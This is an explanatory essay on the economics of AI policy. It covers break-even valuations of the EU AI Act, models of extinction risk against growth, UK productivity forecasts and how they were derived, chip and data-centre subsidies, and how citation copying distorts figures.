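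| Illustrative value of one wrongful decision avoided | Decisions to prevent per year if the Act costs €200 million | If it costs €600 million |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| €10,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| €100,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

At €10,000 per wrongful decision, the roughly 7,425 providers of high-risk systems would each have to avoid three to eight such decisions a year on average. A recruitment tool that screens 100,000 applicants a year would have to make one fewer error for every 12,000 to 37,000 people, which seems achievable. A company whose system makes only a few hundred decisions a year would find it much harder.

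The official cost estimate omits substantial costs, so the true threshold is probably higher. Combining the consultants' costs with the startup study's share of high-risk systems gives a total of up to €1.8 billion a year, and the Act would have to prevent 180,000 wrongful decisions a year to offset that. For a single employer, human oversight costs €5,000 to €8,000 a year by the Commission's figures, so its benefit would cover its cost if it prevented one wrongful decision every 15 to 24 months.

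The €10,000 could be too high, because when software wrongly rejects one applicant, another usually gets the job. Society then loses only the difference between the two applicants' work, plus whatever value it places on fair treatment. The figure could also be too low, because a faulty system may reject the same person repeatedly.

A law can also break even by preventing several kinds of harm at once. Preventing ten deaths valued at €10 million each and 10,000 wrongful decisions valued at €10,000 each would be worth €200 million.

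Officials could have done the same for the delay in the Digital Omnibus. If the harm from each decision is valued at €10,000, harm to 6,800 people would cancel the lowest estimate of the delay's one-off saving (€68 million), and harm to 27,200 would cancel the highest (€272 million). Members of the European Parliament could then have asked whether the delay was likely to harm that many people.

### When a small probability dominates the sum

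The expected loss from a catastrophic risk, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon, is the probability of the catastrophe times the size of the loss. Suppose AI causes ordinary harm worth €1 billion a year and could also cause a catastrophe that kills one million people. If each life is valued at €10 million, the catastrophe would cost €10 trillion.

| Assumed yearly probability of catastrophe | Expected loss per year | Share of all expected harm |
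|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | €10 million | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | €1 billion | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | €10 billion | 91% |

Ten years without a catastrophe would not show which row is right, because even at a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year there is a 99 per cent chance of no catastrophe in that time. The whole assessment then depends on a number that nobody can measure. There is a separate dispute about how much evidence legislators should demand before they act on such a risk.

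Break-even analysis can help here too. In the earlier invented example, ten developers together spent $50 million a year on safety documents and audits. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, these measures break even if they lower its yearly probability by 1 in 20,000. If they remove a tenth of the risk, they break even only if the risk without them is at least 1 in 2,000 a year.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

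The Stanford economist Charles Jones has studied the most extreme case. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but might kill everyone. In the simpler of two models, society should keep using it as long as

yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. For an average American it is about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, multiplying it by 6 gives 6 per cent, which is below the threshold of 10 per cent, so society should use the AI. If the risk is 2 per cent, the result is 12 per cent, and society should shut the AI down at once. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

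If the risk is 1 per cent a year, how long society should continue depends on risk aversion, which in this model describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If risk aversion is 1, society should continue for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If it is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

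The second model assumes a single risk at the moment when society adopts the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

Highest acceptable risk = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI if all goes well)

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% | AI also halves the death rate | Infinite consumption at once, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
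| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because people who already live well gain only a limited amount from more wealth. Longer lives justify far more risk, since they can directly offset the lives at risk. Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and risk aversion of 2, a much lower discount rate cuts it from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if AI halves the death rate.

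Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), calculate that a one-off risk of extinction is acceptable only below 0.28 per cent. This is less than a seventeenth of Jones's 4.9 per cent, even though they assume that AI raises growth to 30 per cent and use a risk aversion of only 1.5. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how the model is built.

Jones's comparison also leaves out some of the choices governments have. Society could wait until safety research has lowered the risk, as Jones acknowledges. Houlden adds this option in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, along with economic growth from other sources, and finds a weaker case for accepting high risks.

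### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In the 2025 paper, Jones takes it for granted that companies will develop advanced AI, and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. In the model, spending reduces the risk of extinction, but each further dollar achieves less:

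Remaining risk = initial risk × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)]

Here x is the share of GDP that society spends each year, φ is the part of the risk that money can remove, and α describes how effective the spending is. Jones's main case assumes a 1 per cent risk at the end of ten years, half of which is avoidable, and assumes that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

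| Assumed risk without any spending | Best spending per year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 5% | about 33% |

Jones gives the first four results, and the last comes from solving the same equation. With the other inputs unchanged, the best level of spending is zero if the assumed risk is below about 0.24 per cent. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. People who disagree about the probability can therefore use this model to justify anything from spending nothing to spending a third of the economy.

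The effectiveness of spending is just as uncertain. If spending a year's GDP would remove only 20 per cent of the avoidable risk, the best level of spending falls from 15.8 to 7.2 per cent. No record exists for estimating this effectiveness, and it may differ considerably between safety research and the paperwork that a law requires.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. Spending at least 1 per cent was best in 65 per cent of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33 per cent. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not the odds that spending is worthwhile. When the initial risk could be as high as 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP, and the share of runs in which spending nothing was best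 fell to 13 per cent.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending to reduce the risk of catastrophes, even without any special concern for the distant future. But *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that models like Jones's assume a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, and leave out whether it would have a reason to.

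### Objections to putting numbers on harm

Critics can fairly object that the probabilities in these models are invented, as Jones acknowledges. Some methods don't require the analyst to supply a probability. A break-even calculation or a table of acceptable risks gives a threshold that readers can compare with their own estimate. This works well for wrongful decisions, because readers can judge whether a reduction of three to eight per company is realistic. The comparison is harder for extinction, since few people have good grounds for choosing between 0.2 and 2 per cent, and the threshold itself ranges from 1.9 to 35 per cent depending on the assumed risk aversion.

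A figure such as 8.1 per cent of GDP also looks far more exact than it is. Jones cautions that none of the results in the growth paper are predictive or prescriptive, according to Stanford GSB Insights (2024). Officials can reduce this false precision in an impact assessment by publishing the range, and the input that most affects it, instead of an average.

A more fundamental objection is that rights should not be traded against other benefits. If officials add up all gains and losses in euros, a system that discriminates against a few thousand people could pass because it saves millions of others a little time. People have rights partly so that others cannot use such a sum to decide how to treat them, which is a good reason not to base the decision on the total alone.

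It is a weaker reason for having no numbers at all, because any decision about how far to protect people implies some value for that protection. The European Commission came close to saying this in 2021. It described recruitment software that would be profitable only if its provider did not have to prevent discrimination against women, and wrote that the right to non-discrimination there "prevails over the loss of economic activity".

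The Commission applied that principle only up to a point. It rejected regulating all AI systems because the costs would be disproportionate, although it expected this to protect people better. It estimated that this would cost €4 billion to €6 billion a year, which is €3.4 billion to €5.8 billion more than regulating only high-risk systems. At the illustrative €10,000 per wrongful decision, the wider law would have to prevent an additional 340,000 to 580,000 such decisions a year to justify its extra cost, and the Commission in effect judged that it would not. That judgement may well be right, but the Commission never stated it explicitly enough for anyone to dispute it.

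## Growth forecasts behind AI industrial policy

Officials often estimate the growth that AI will bring, but they rarely put a value on the harm that an AI law prevents. In January 2026 the UK government estimated that AI could add between £55 billion and £140 billion to the country's annual output in 2030. It repeated the range in its assessment of the copyright options, and again when it announced funding to help firms adopt AI. Such forecasts cover AI in general, so they can't show whether a particular subsidy is worth its cost.

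### Four numbers multiplied together

Many forecasts of AI's effect on growth build on a model that the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published in 2024. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, write its formula as a product of four numbers:

Productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those where AI is profitable × labour cost saved per task × labour's share of cost

A task is exposed if AI could do it or make it much faster. Many exposed tasks stay as they are because AI would cost more than it saves, hence the second number. The last number is there because AI saves wages but not the cost of offices or machines. Acemoglu's inputs give:

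19.9% × 23% × 27% × 57% ≈ 0.7%

AI would therefore change 4.6 per cent of all tasks in the economy within ten years (19.9% × 23%) and cut the total cost of those tasks by about 15 per cent (27% × 57%). Multiplying the two results gives a 0.7 per cent gain in total factor productivity over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Total factor productivity is the output that a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

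Aghion and Bunel put their own reading of the evidence into the same formula and get almost ten times as much.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saved per task | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of cost | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

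Exposure is the input that makes the most difference, and it has the weakest basis. Acemoglu's 19.9 per cent comes from researchers who judged individual tasks. The 60 per cent comes from an index that compares what AI can do with the abilities each occupation requires. This figure is the share of workers in exposed jobs, and they may still spend half the day on things AI can't do. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that it is not a share of GDP, but assume the two are similar. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* warns that nobody has extensively validated such indices against real outcomes.

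The share of profitable tasks comes from a study of computer vision, in which firms would have gained from using AI in only 23 per cent of suitable tasks at the prices of the time. Acemoglu kept that share for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22 per cent a year, which raises the share to about 50 per cent. Their argument is stronger on this input, because AI has clearly become cheaper. But both percentages are based on image recognition, which is a narrow basis for a forecast about chatbots and software agents.

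Aghion and Bunel also use a simpler method, which assumes that AI will raise productivity growth as much as earlier technologies did. Labour productivity in Europe grew by 1.8 per cent a year before the First World War and by 3.1 per cent in the 1920s, when factories were switching to electric motors. In the United States, growth rose from 1.4 to 2.2 per cent a year as computers and the internet spread. Applied to AI, these increases give 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. This attributes the entire acceleration in each period to one technology. The forecast's timing also depends on the start date chosen for AI. Aghion and Bunel expect gains within a few years because electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity and they count from the 1990s for AI. Counting from the release of ChatGPT would move the gains to the 2050s.

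### What faster models do to the formula

Acemoglu's estimate of a 27 per cent saving comes from experiments with the AI tools of 2022 and 2023. Two later analyses replace it with figures for newer models and get much larger results, though partly for reasons unrelated to the models.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments in which each year of progress in the best models cut the time for professional tasks by another 8 per cent. From this it projects an average productivity boost of 175 per cent over the coming decade, and multiplies:

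19.9% × 175.1% × 57% ≈ 20%

That is 28 times Acemoglu's result. But the calculation leaves out the share of tasks where AI is profitable, which Acemoglu puts at 23 per cent. This omission alone makes the result more than four times larger. The calculation also treats a productivity gain as a cost saving. The two are nearly equal when small, but no firm can save 175 per cent of a task's cost. Someone who gets 175 per cent more done per hour needs 36 per cent of the original time, so the firm saves 64 per cent. With that saving, the formula gives about 7 per cent over ten years, and including Acemoglu's 23 per cent lowers this to 1.7 per cent.

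Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published an estimate of 1.8 points a year in January 2026. *AI Economics* (2026) compares it with Acemoglu's and finds that both cover about the same share of wages, 18 to 20 per cent. But in Acemoglu's sources, workers finished tasks 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, while Anthropic's users finished theirs 9 to 12 times as fast. Anthropic also drops the profitability share, on the grounds that people who already use Claude for a task must find it worthwhile. These two changes alone raise Acemoglu's 0.07 points to about 1 point a year. When Anthropic allows for tasks that Claude fails at and for new bottlenecks elsewhere, its estimate falls to between 0.7 and 1.2 points.

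People bring Claude the tasks it is good at, so these speed-ups probably overstate what it would do for an average exposed task. Anthropic also sells Claude, which gives it an interest in high figures. Still, savings measured on early 2023 chatbots are clearly out of date, and a forecast that relies on them probably uses too low a value for that input.

Estimates across the literature range from below 1 per cent to 35 per cent over a decade, according to *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The paper notes that most studies of AI's effect on whole economies are still essentially theoretical. Governments already use such estimates when considering budgets. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies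 Acemoglu's framework to the United States and estimates that AI would reduce federal deficits by $400 billion, a figure its economists call very preliminary.

### How 0.4 to 1.3 points became £55–140 billion

The UK figure originates in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, by OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025). For each sector, they multiply a 30 per cent productivity gain on tasks done with AI by the share of tasks exposed and the share of firms that use AI intensively. They model adoption on electricity in the slow scenario, computers and the internet in the medium one, and mobile phones in the fast one. They estimate that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in UK labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour. Gains in labour productivity are larger than gains in total factor productivity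 because firms also invest more. In the OECD's earlier *Miracle or Myth*, 0.25 to 0.6 points of total factor productivity growth corresponded to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth.

The UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026) gives the full method for turning these rates into pounds, with a worked example, which is more than most departments publish. In the medium scenario, 0.97 points a year add up to 10.1 per cent by 2034. Officials assume that intensive adoption grows by a constant factor each year, from 5 per cent of firms in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2034. It then stands at 19.2 per cent in 2030, or 40.8 per cent of its final level, so they count 40.8 per cent of the final gain:

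10.1% × 40.8% × £2,840 billion ≈ £117 billion

This is more cautious than simply compounding 0.97 per cent for six years, which would give about £169 billion. But the formula contains a slip. Applied to 2024, it gives a gain of 1.1 per cent, or £28 billion, before any of the decade's growth could have taken place. The reason is that officials credit the future gain to all firms that use AI, including the 5 per cent that already did so at the start and whose output is already in the baseline. Counting only new adopters lowers every scenario:

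| Scenario | Intensive adoption in 2034 | Official method, 2030 | Counting only new adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | £55 billion | £44 billion |
| Medium | 47% | £117 billion | £97 billion |
| Rapid | 60% | £141 billion | £120 billion |

The shape of the curve may have the opposite effect. The OECD economists expect adoption to follow an S-curve, rising quickly in the middle and then levelling off. The government's curve keeps accelerating until 2034, so more of the gain comes after 2030.

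A larger problem is that the range leaves out one of the main uncertainties, the size of the gain per task. The scenarios differ in how many firms adopt AI and how many tasks it can help with, but all of them assume a 30 per cent gain per task. Bellon and colleagues put the gain at 15 to 55 per cent. If the OECD's growth rates change in proportion to this gain, the government's method gives £27 billion for the slow scenario with a 15 per cent gain, and £272 billion for the rapid scenario with a 55 per cent gain.

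It is also hard to check whether the UK is on course. The OECD had no comparable UK data on intensive AI use, so the 5 per cent figure for 2024 is an estimate based on the country's skills, digital networks and mix of industries. The UK government cites a survey in which 25 per cent of firms used some form of AI in January 2026, up from 16 per cent a year earlier. That survey counts firms where someone occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot, a level of use the OECD deliberately excluded.

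The government assumes that the AI sector will grow by 10 to 40 per cent a year, well below the 79 per cent a year it grew from 2022 to 2024. If that growth continued, the sector would produce about £388 billion in 2030, or a seventh of the economy, so officials were right not to extend the trend. The growth of a new sector is also poor evidence of growth in the economy, because a software company that turns to AI adds to the AI sector's output and may subtract just as much from another sector's.

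### The larger numbers in the AI Opportunities Action Plan

The government had previously used a much higher figure in the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which cited an estimate that AI could add £400 billion by 2030. The UK government's *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025) attributes the estimate to *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, which Public First wrote for Google. Google's *UK AI Opportunity Agenda* describes the sum as equivalent to GDP growth of 2.6 per cent a year.

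If £400 billion is the extra output in 2030 alone, it is 14 per cent of the output the government expects that year without the AI gains. Even the OECD's rapid scenario reaches only 13.5 per cent, in 2034. Consultants for Google, which sells AI services, made the £400 billion estimate long before the OECD's British figures came out. The government's explainer with the lower range appeared on 28 January 2026. On the same day, *AI Skills Boost* (Smith, 2026), a post on the blog of the government agency Skills England, still gave AI's potential as £400 billion.

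When ministers launched the plan, they cited another estimate, that AI could raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year, worth up to an average of £47 billion a year over a decade. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI-fuelled industrial strategy* attributes this estimate to the IMF. The 1.5 points probably come from an April 2024 IMF analysis of the UK, which BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported on.

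The £47 billion and £400 billion figures are claims of similar size. An extra 1.5 per cent of UK output was worth about £39 billion in 2024, and each year's gain adds to those before it. So the £47 billion looks like the average increase from one year to the next, which would leave annual output about £470 billion higher after ten years.

Later estimates are lower. Bellon and colleagues, citing other IMF research, put the UK's gain in total factor productivity at 0.1 to 0.5 points a year. Converted at the OECD's ratio, this is at most about 0.8 points of labour productivity, roughly half the 1.5 that ministers had quoted. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's budget watchdog, published its own analysis in *Forecasting productivity* (2025). According to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025), it expects a gain of up to 0.8 points within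 ten years, mostly in the second half of the decade.

*The UK's £1 trillion AI opportunity*, by the consultancy BCG, assumes a gain of 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year, which is below the OECD's scenarios for the UK. Its total of £400 billion to £1 trillion is still larger than the government's £55–140 billion because it adds up the extra output of ten years, whereas the government's figure is for a single year.

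### What a subsidy has to show

To justify public spending on AI, a government has to show that AI will raise output, that its subsidy will lead to AI investment or use that would not have happened anyway, and that the extra gain is larger than the cost. All the forecasts above concern only the first of these.

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) recommends expanding the state's AI computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030 and creating "AI Growth Zones", where data centres get faster planning approval and power. But under the plan, publicly controlled computers would be the smallest part of the country's supply, and British firms can use models that run abroad. The UK could therefore gain most of the £117 billion even if it built very few data centres.

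The plan also gives other reasons for domestic computers, including research and access to critical services when markets are disrupted. Bellon and colleagues support the argument about access, and estimate that even a moderate loss of access to foreign models could cause large losses of output. This argument treats domestic computers as insurance, so officials would have to estimate how likely a disruption is and how much the protection would cost.

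The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) presents the £55–140 billion alongside more than £200 million of support for skills and adoption. The support would pay for itself in 2030 alone if it produced 0.17 per cent of the medium gain of £117 billion. Almost any programme would look like good value when compared with a gain that large, even if the programme had no effect.

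Bellon and colleagues come closer to evaluating a policy. Using a model of how British firms adopt AI, they find that halving regulatory constraints and expanding the supply of AI skills could together raise AI's contribution to output by two thirds. This at least separates the effect of policy from the effect of AI. But a minister cannot enact "halving regulatory constraints", and the estimate does not include what the public would lose if some of those constraints were useful.

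### Additionality, displacement and multipliers

Additionality is the part of an investment or benefit that would not have happened without the policy. The government's AI training programme shows why it matters. Officials want to train 10 million workers by 2030 and assume that training raises each one's output by 1 per cent:

10 million × £77,000 × 1% = £7.7 billion a year

They describe the 1 per cent as cautious and the result as highly uncertain, but the calculation also assumes that none of the 10 million would have learned to use AI without the programme. By January 2026, partner companies had reported about a million completed courses. That total includes the partners' own employees, and partners such as Accenture, Google and Microsoft would surely have trained many of their staff in AI anyway. It also counts courses rather than people, so someone who takes three appears three times.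 If half of the 10 million would have had similar training without the programme, its benefit falls to £3.85 billion a year.

The timing of an investment can also indicate whether it is additional. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan government response* cites more than £25 billion of private investment in UK data centres announced since July 2024. Companies made those announcements before the first AI Growth Zone existed. Some may have expected government help, but the investment can't automatically be counted as a result of the plan.

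Displacement is activity that a subsidy moves from elsewhere. A new data centre may hire electricians who would otherwise have built housing, or attract a company from the next county. A job multiplier works in the opposite direction by adding jobs at suppliers and in the shops where new employees spend their wages. Evaluators can combine all three:

Net jobs = announced jobs × additionality × (1 − displacement) × multiplier

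Suppose a subsidized company announces 100 jobs. Half would have come without the subsidy, a quarter of the rest displace other jobs, and the multiplier is 1.5. The subsidy then creates 100 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 56 jobs. Applying only the multiplier, as a press release might, would give 150 jobs.

Multipliers can be very large. In 2021 the US Semiconductor Industry Association and the consultancy Oxford Economics calculated that each job in the chip industry supports another 5.7 elsewhere in the American economy. Such figures come from tables of what industries buy from each other, and describe the existing industry's links to the rest of the economy. They overstate what a new factory adds when suppliers are at capacity and skilled workers already have jobs.

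### What auditors found about chip subsidies

The Commission proposed the European Chips Act without an impact assessment. The best later evidence on it comes from the European Court of Auditors, which in April 2025 compared the Act's target with the Commission's own projections. The target was for the EU to make 20 per cent of the world's chips by value in 2030. In July 2024, the Commission forecast that the EU's share would rise from 9.8 per cent in 2022 to 11.7 per cent in 2030, which is less than a fifth of the planned increase.

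The auditors also found that the Commission controlled only about €4.5 billion, or 5 per cent, of the €86 billion that the Act was expected to bring in by 2030. The rest depended on national governments and companies. By comparison, the largest chip makers had budgeted €405 billion for investment over three years. A few big projects made up much of the plan, so cancelling one could remove a large part of the planned investment. In July 2025, Intel dropped its planned €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, although Germany had offered almost €10 billion in subsidies.

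The audit shows that the EU will probably miss its target, but not how much the Act achieved. The EU's share might have fallen without the Act, since the United States, China and others were subsidising their own factories. Measuring the Act's effect would require an estimate of what the share would have been without it, which a comparison with the target does not provide.

American chip subsidies raise the question of additionality even more directly. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC announced a $12 billion factory in Arizona in May 2020, more than two years before Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act. By November 2024, when TSMC received its $6.6 billion award under the Act, its plans had grown to more than $65 billion. It would be wrong to attribute that whole sum to the award, since it includes the 2020 factory, but excluding all of the original $12 billion would be too strict, because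 TSMC had said from the start that it expected federal support. Demand for AI chips also surged in those years, which would have favoured expansion anyway. In March 2025 TSMC promised another $100 billion without a new grant, while President Trump was threatening tariffs on imported chips.

The Peterson Institute for International Economics has estimated that the CHIPS Act costs taxpayers about $185,000 a year for each job it creates, roughly twice the average pay in the industry. Congress mainly wanted a secure supply of advanced chips, so although this would be a very poor result for a jobs programme, it doesn't show whether the country got that supply at a reasonable price.

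### EU investment in AI

EU leaders have mostly promoted their AI plans by citing amounts of investment. In February 2025 the Commission launched InvestAI, which is supposed to mobilise €200 billion. A group of investors and companies had already pledged about €150 billion of that. Investment is a cost, and it becomes a gain only if the data centres and companies it pays for produce more than the same money would have produced elsewhere.

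The Court of Auditors had examined an earlier round of such targets in May 2024. The Commission's 2018 plan aimed for €20 billion of public and private investment in AI over three years, and then €20 billion a year. The auditors found that the Commission had increased its own spending on AI research but had not updated the targets since 2018, and had no proper system for monitoring whether the investments worked. Over the plan's first years, the gap in AI investment between the EU and the United States more than doubled. As with chips, the gap alone does not prove that EU money was wasted, but the Commission lacks the monitoring data to show that it was well spent.

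### Tax exemptions for data centres

American states compete for data centres by exempting them from sales tax on servers and other equipment. Virginia has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. A December 2024 study by its legislature's auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), estimated that the industry supports 74,000 jobs and adds $9.1 billion a year to the state's GDP. Most of this comes from construction. A typical large data centre employs about 1,500 people at the peak of building work and about 50 once it is running.

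The exemption saved companies about $928 million in fiscal year 2023. JLARC found that the state got back about 48 cents through additional economic activity for each dollar of revenue it gave up. JLARC still considered the exemption's economic benefits moderate and better than those of many other incentives.

How good a deal this is depends on how many data centres would have come anyway. In a 2019 study, JLARC assumed that 90 per cent of the exempted investment would have gone elsewhere without the tax break. An audit for the state of Georgia in 2022 came to nearly the opposite view, estimating that about 70 per cent would have happened regardless. Applied to Virginia's 74,000 jobs, the two estimates give very different prices for the same exemption:

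| Share of investment due to the exemption | Jobs due to the exemption | Forgone tax per job and year |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as JLARC assumed | 66,600 | $13,900 |
| 30%, as in the Georgia audit | 22,200 | $41,800 |

The true share may differ between the states. Virginia had dense fibre networks and many existing customers, so companies had reasons to build there even without a tax break. But most competing states offer similar exemptions, so a state that abolished its own could quickly lose projects. An exemption that only moves a data centre from Ohio to Virginia adds no computing power nationally.

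JLARC also looked at costs outside the state budget. It expected unconstrained electricity demand in Virginia to double within ten years, mainly because of data centres, and warned that this could raise household bills. Neither the 48 cents nor the cost per job includes any such increase.

### What AI has done to productivity so far

By late 2026 researchers could compare some of the forecasts' inputs with what happened in workplaces. The clearest warning comes from programming, where AI has been most useful. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan reported the findings in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

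The formula's figure for the saving per task usually comes from experiments on a single step. In one of the three studies behind Aghion and Bunel's 40 per cent figure, programmers with an AI assistant finished a coding exercise in 55.8 per cent less time. But somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and find users, and the extra code goes unused until that work is done. Software releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because they don't capture better quality or software that companies write for their own use.

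Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with official records of their pay and hours. They report that chatbot users saved about 3 per cent of their working time, with no significant effect on earnings or hours. Acemoglu's inputs imply a saving of 1.2 per cent of all working time in the economy (4.6% × 27%), and Aghion and Bunel's imply 12 per cent (60% × 50% × 40%). The Danish result is much closer to Acemoglu's, even though it comes from occupations where AI should help more than average. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, while the forecasts cover ten years.

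Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 company executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia. They reported in early 2026 that more than 80 per cent of the executives had seen no effect of AI on employment or productivity in the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or a little under 0.5 percentage points a year, which is near the bottom of the OECD's range for the UK.

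Results like these go out of date quickly. In a randomised experiment in early 2025, the research group METR found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. A year later, METR thought that newer tools probably sped programmers up, but it could no longer measure this well because many programmers refused to do tasks without AI.

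The official UK range could therefore be too low or too high. It assumes that AI's capabilities will not improve significantly beyond software built around the language models of 2023. Models have since become far more capable, so more tasks are exposed and the saving on each may exceed 30 per cent. Aghion and Bunel add that AI could permanently raise growth by speeding up research, an effect their formula leaves out. Growth could also be lower than forecast because of slow reorganisation within firms, a lack of competition among AI suppliers, and the bottlenecks that kept a 180 per cent increase in coding from producing an equal increase in software.

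A higher growth forecast would not necessarily strengthen the case for subsidies. If AI saves firms a lot of money, most will adopt it without help, so grants for adoption will mostly pay for what firms would have done anyway.

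## How figures pass from one document to the next

A figure such as Google's £400 billion for the UK can stay in use even after better ones exist, and people who copy it may leave out its conditions. After a few rounds of copying, a range may have become a single number, and an assumption may look like a finding. A reader who sees the number in five documents may then mistake it for the result of five independent estimates.

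### How copying built a medical belief

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced this process for the belief that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in the muscles of people with a rare muscle disease and damages them. Greenberg searched a large database of medical research for every English-language paper on the claim and found 242, which cited each other 675 times on this point. Greenberg then classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical, and followed the chains that the citations formed.

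Four papers from a single laboratory reported data that supported the claim, and six reported data that weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to these ten. Later authors mostly ignored the other six, although nobody had refuted them.

Many authors cited reviews instead of data. Four reviews by one research group, none with new data, were part of 95 per cent of all citation chains. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations rose sevenfold, while the number of supportive chains rose 777-fold. Greenberg calls this growth without new evidence "amplification".

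Some authors also misstated what their sources had found. In one study, three of five patients showed no sign of the protein or its precursor, and the other two had the precursor in only a few muscle fibres. Three later papers cited this study as confirmation. Other researchers had suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited them when it stated as fact that the deposits come first. Nine of the 37 citations for this claim about timing were to papers that did not discuss timing.

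Greenberg found the same distortions in successful applications for US government research grants, so they also influenced how money was spent. Greenberg chose a single belief to study, so the study shows how distortion works but not how common it is. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports a similar pattern in research on lung surgery. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* examines bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, and finds that studies reporting harm were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as studies reporting none. Selective citation can therefore strengthen the case for regulation as well as the case against it.

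The closest comparable work on policy documents is about water. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) traces the claims that irrigation produces 40 per cent of the world's crops and takes 70 per cent of the fresh water people withdraw. The World Bank has used the 70 per cent figure to argue that farms will have to give up water to industry and households. The researchers compiled 3,693 documents, including reports by the World Bank and the United Nations. Only about 1.5 per cent of the documents cited for these figures contained original data. Between 60 and 80 per cent of the citation chains ended in a document that had no data or did not even contain the figure.

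The earliest original source for the 40 per cent was a forecast of how much of the world's grain would have to come from irrigated land in 2000. When Puy and colleagues recalculated both shares from the available data, they got 18 to 50 per cent for crops and 45 to 90 per cent for water. The familiar figures could still be right, but wide repetition is not evidence for them.

During copying, an uncertain claim became definite in about 9 per cent of the chains, and a definite claim became uncertain in about 8 per cent.

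### How 17 per cent became €31 billion

From their estimate that compliance would cost about 17 per cent of an AI system's price, the European Commission's consultants projected the cost to the whole EU for each year up to 2025. They made separate projections for a law covering all AI and a law covering only high-risk systems, so that the Commission could compare the two. Adding up their yearly figures gives these totals:

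| Total for 2021–25 | Lower market forecast | Higher market forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All AI systems, no deduction for work firms already do | €13.6 billion | €31.3 billion |
| All AI systems, after the deduction | €10.4 billion | €24.2 billion |
| High-risk systems only (10%), after the deduction | €1.0 billion | €2.4 billion |

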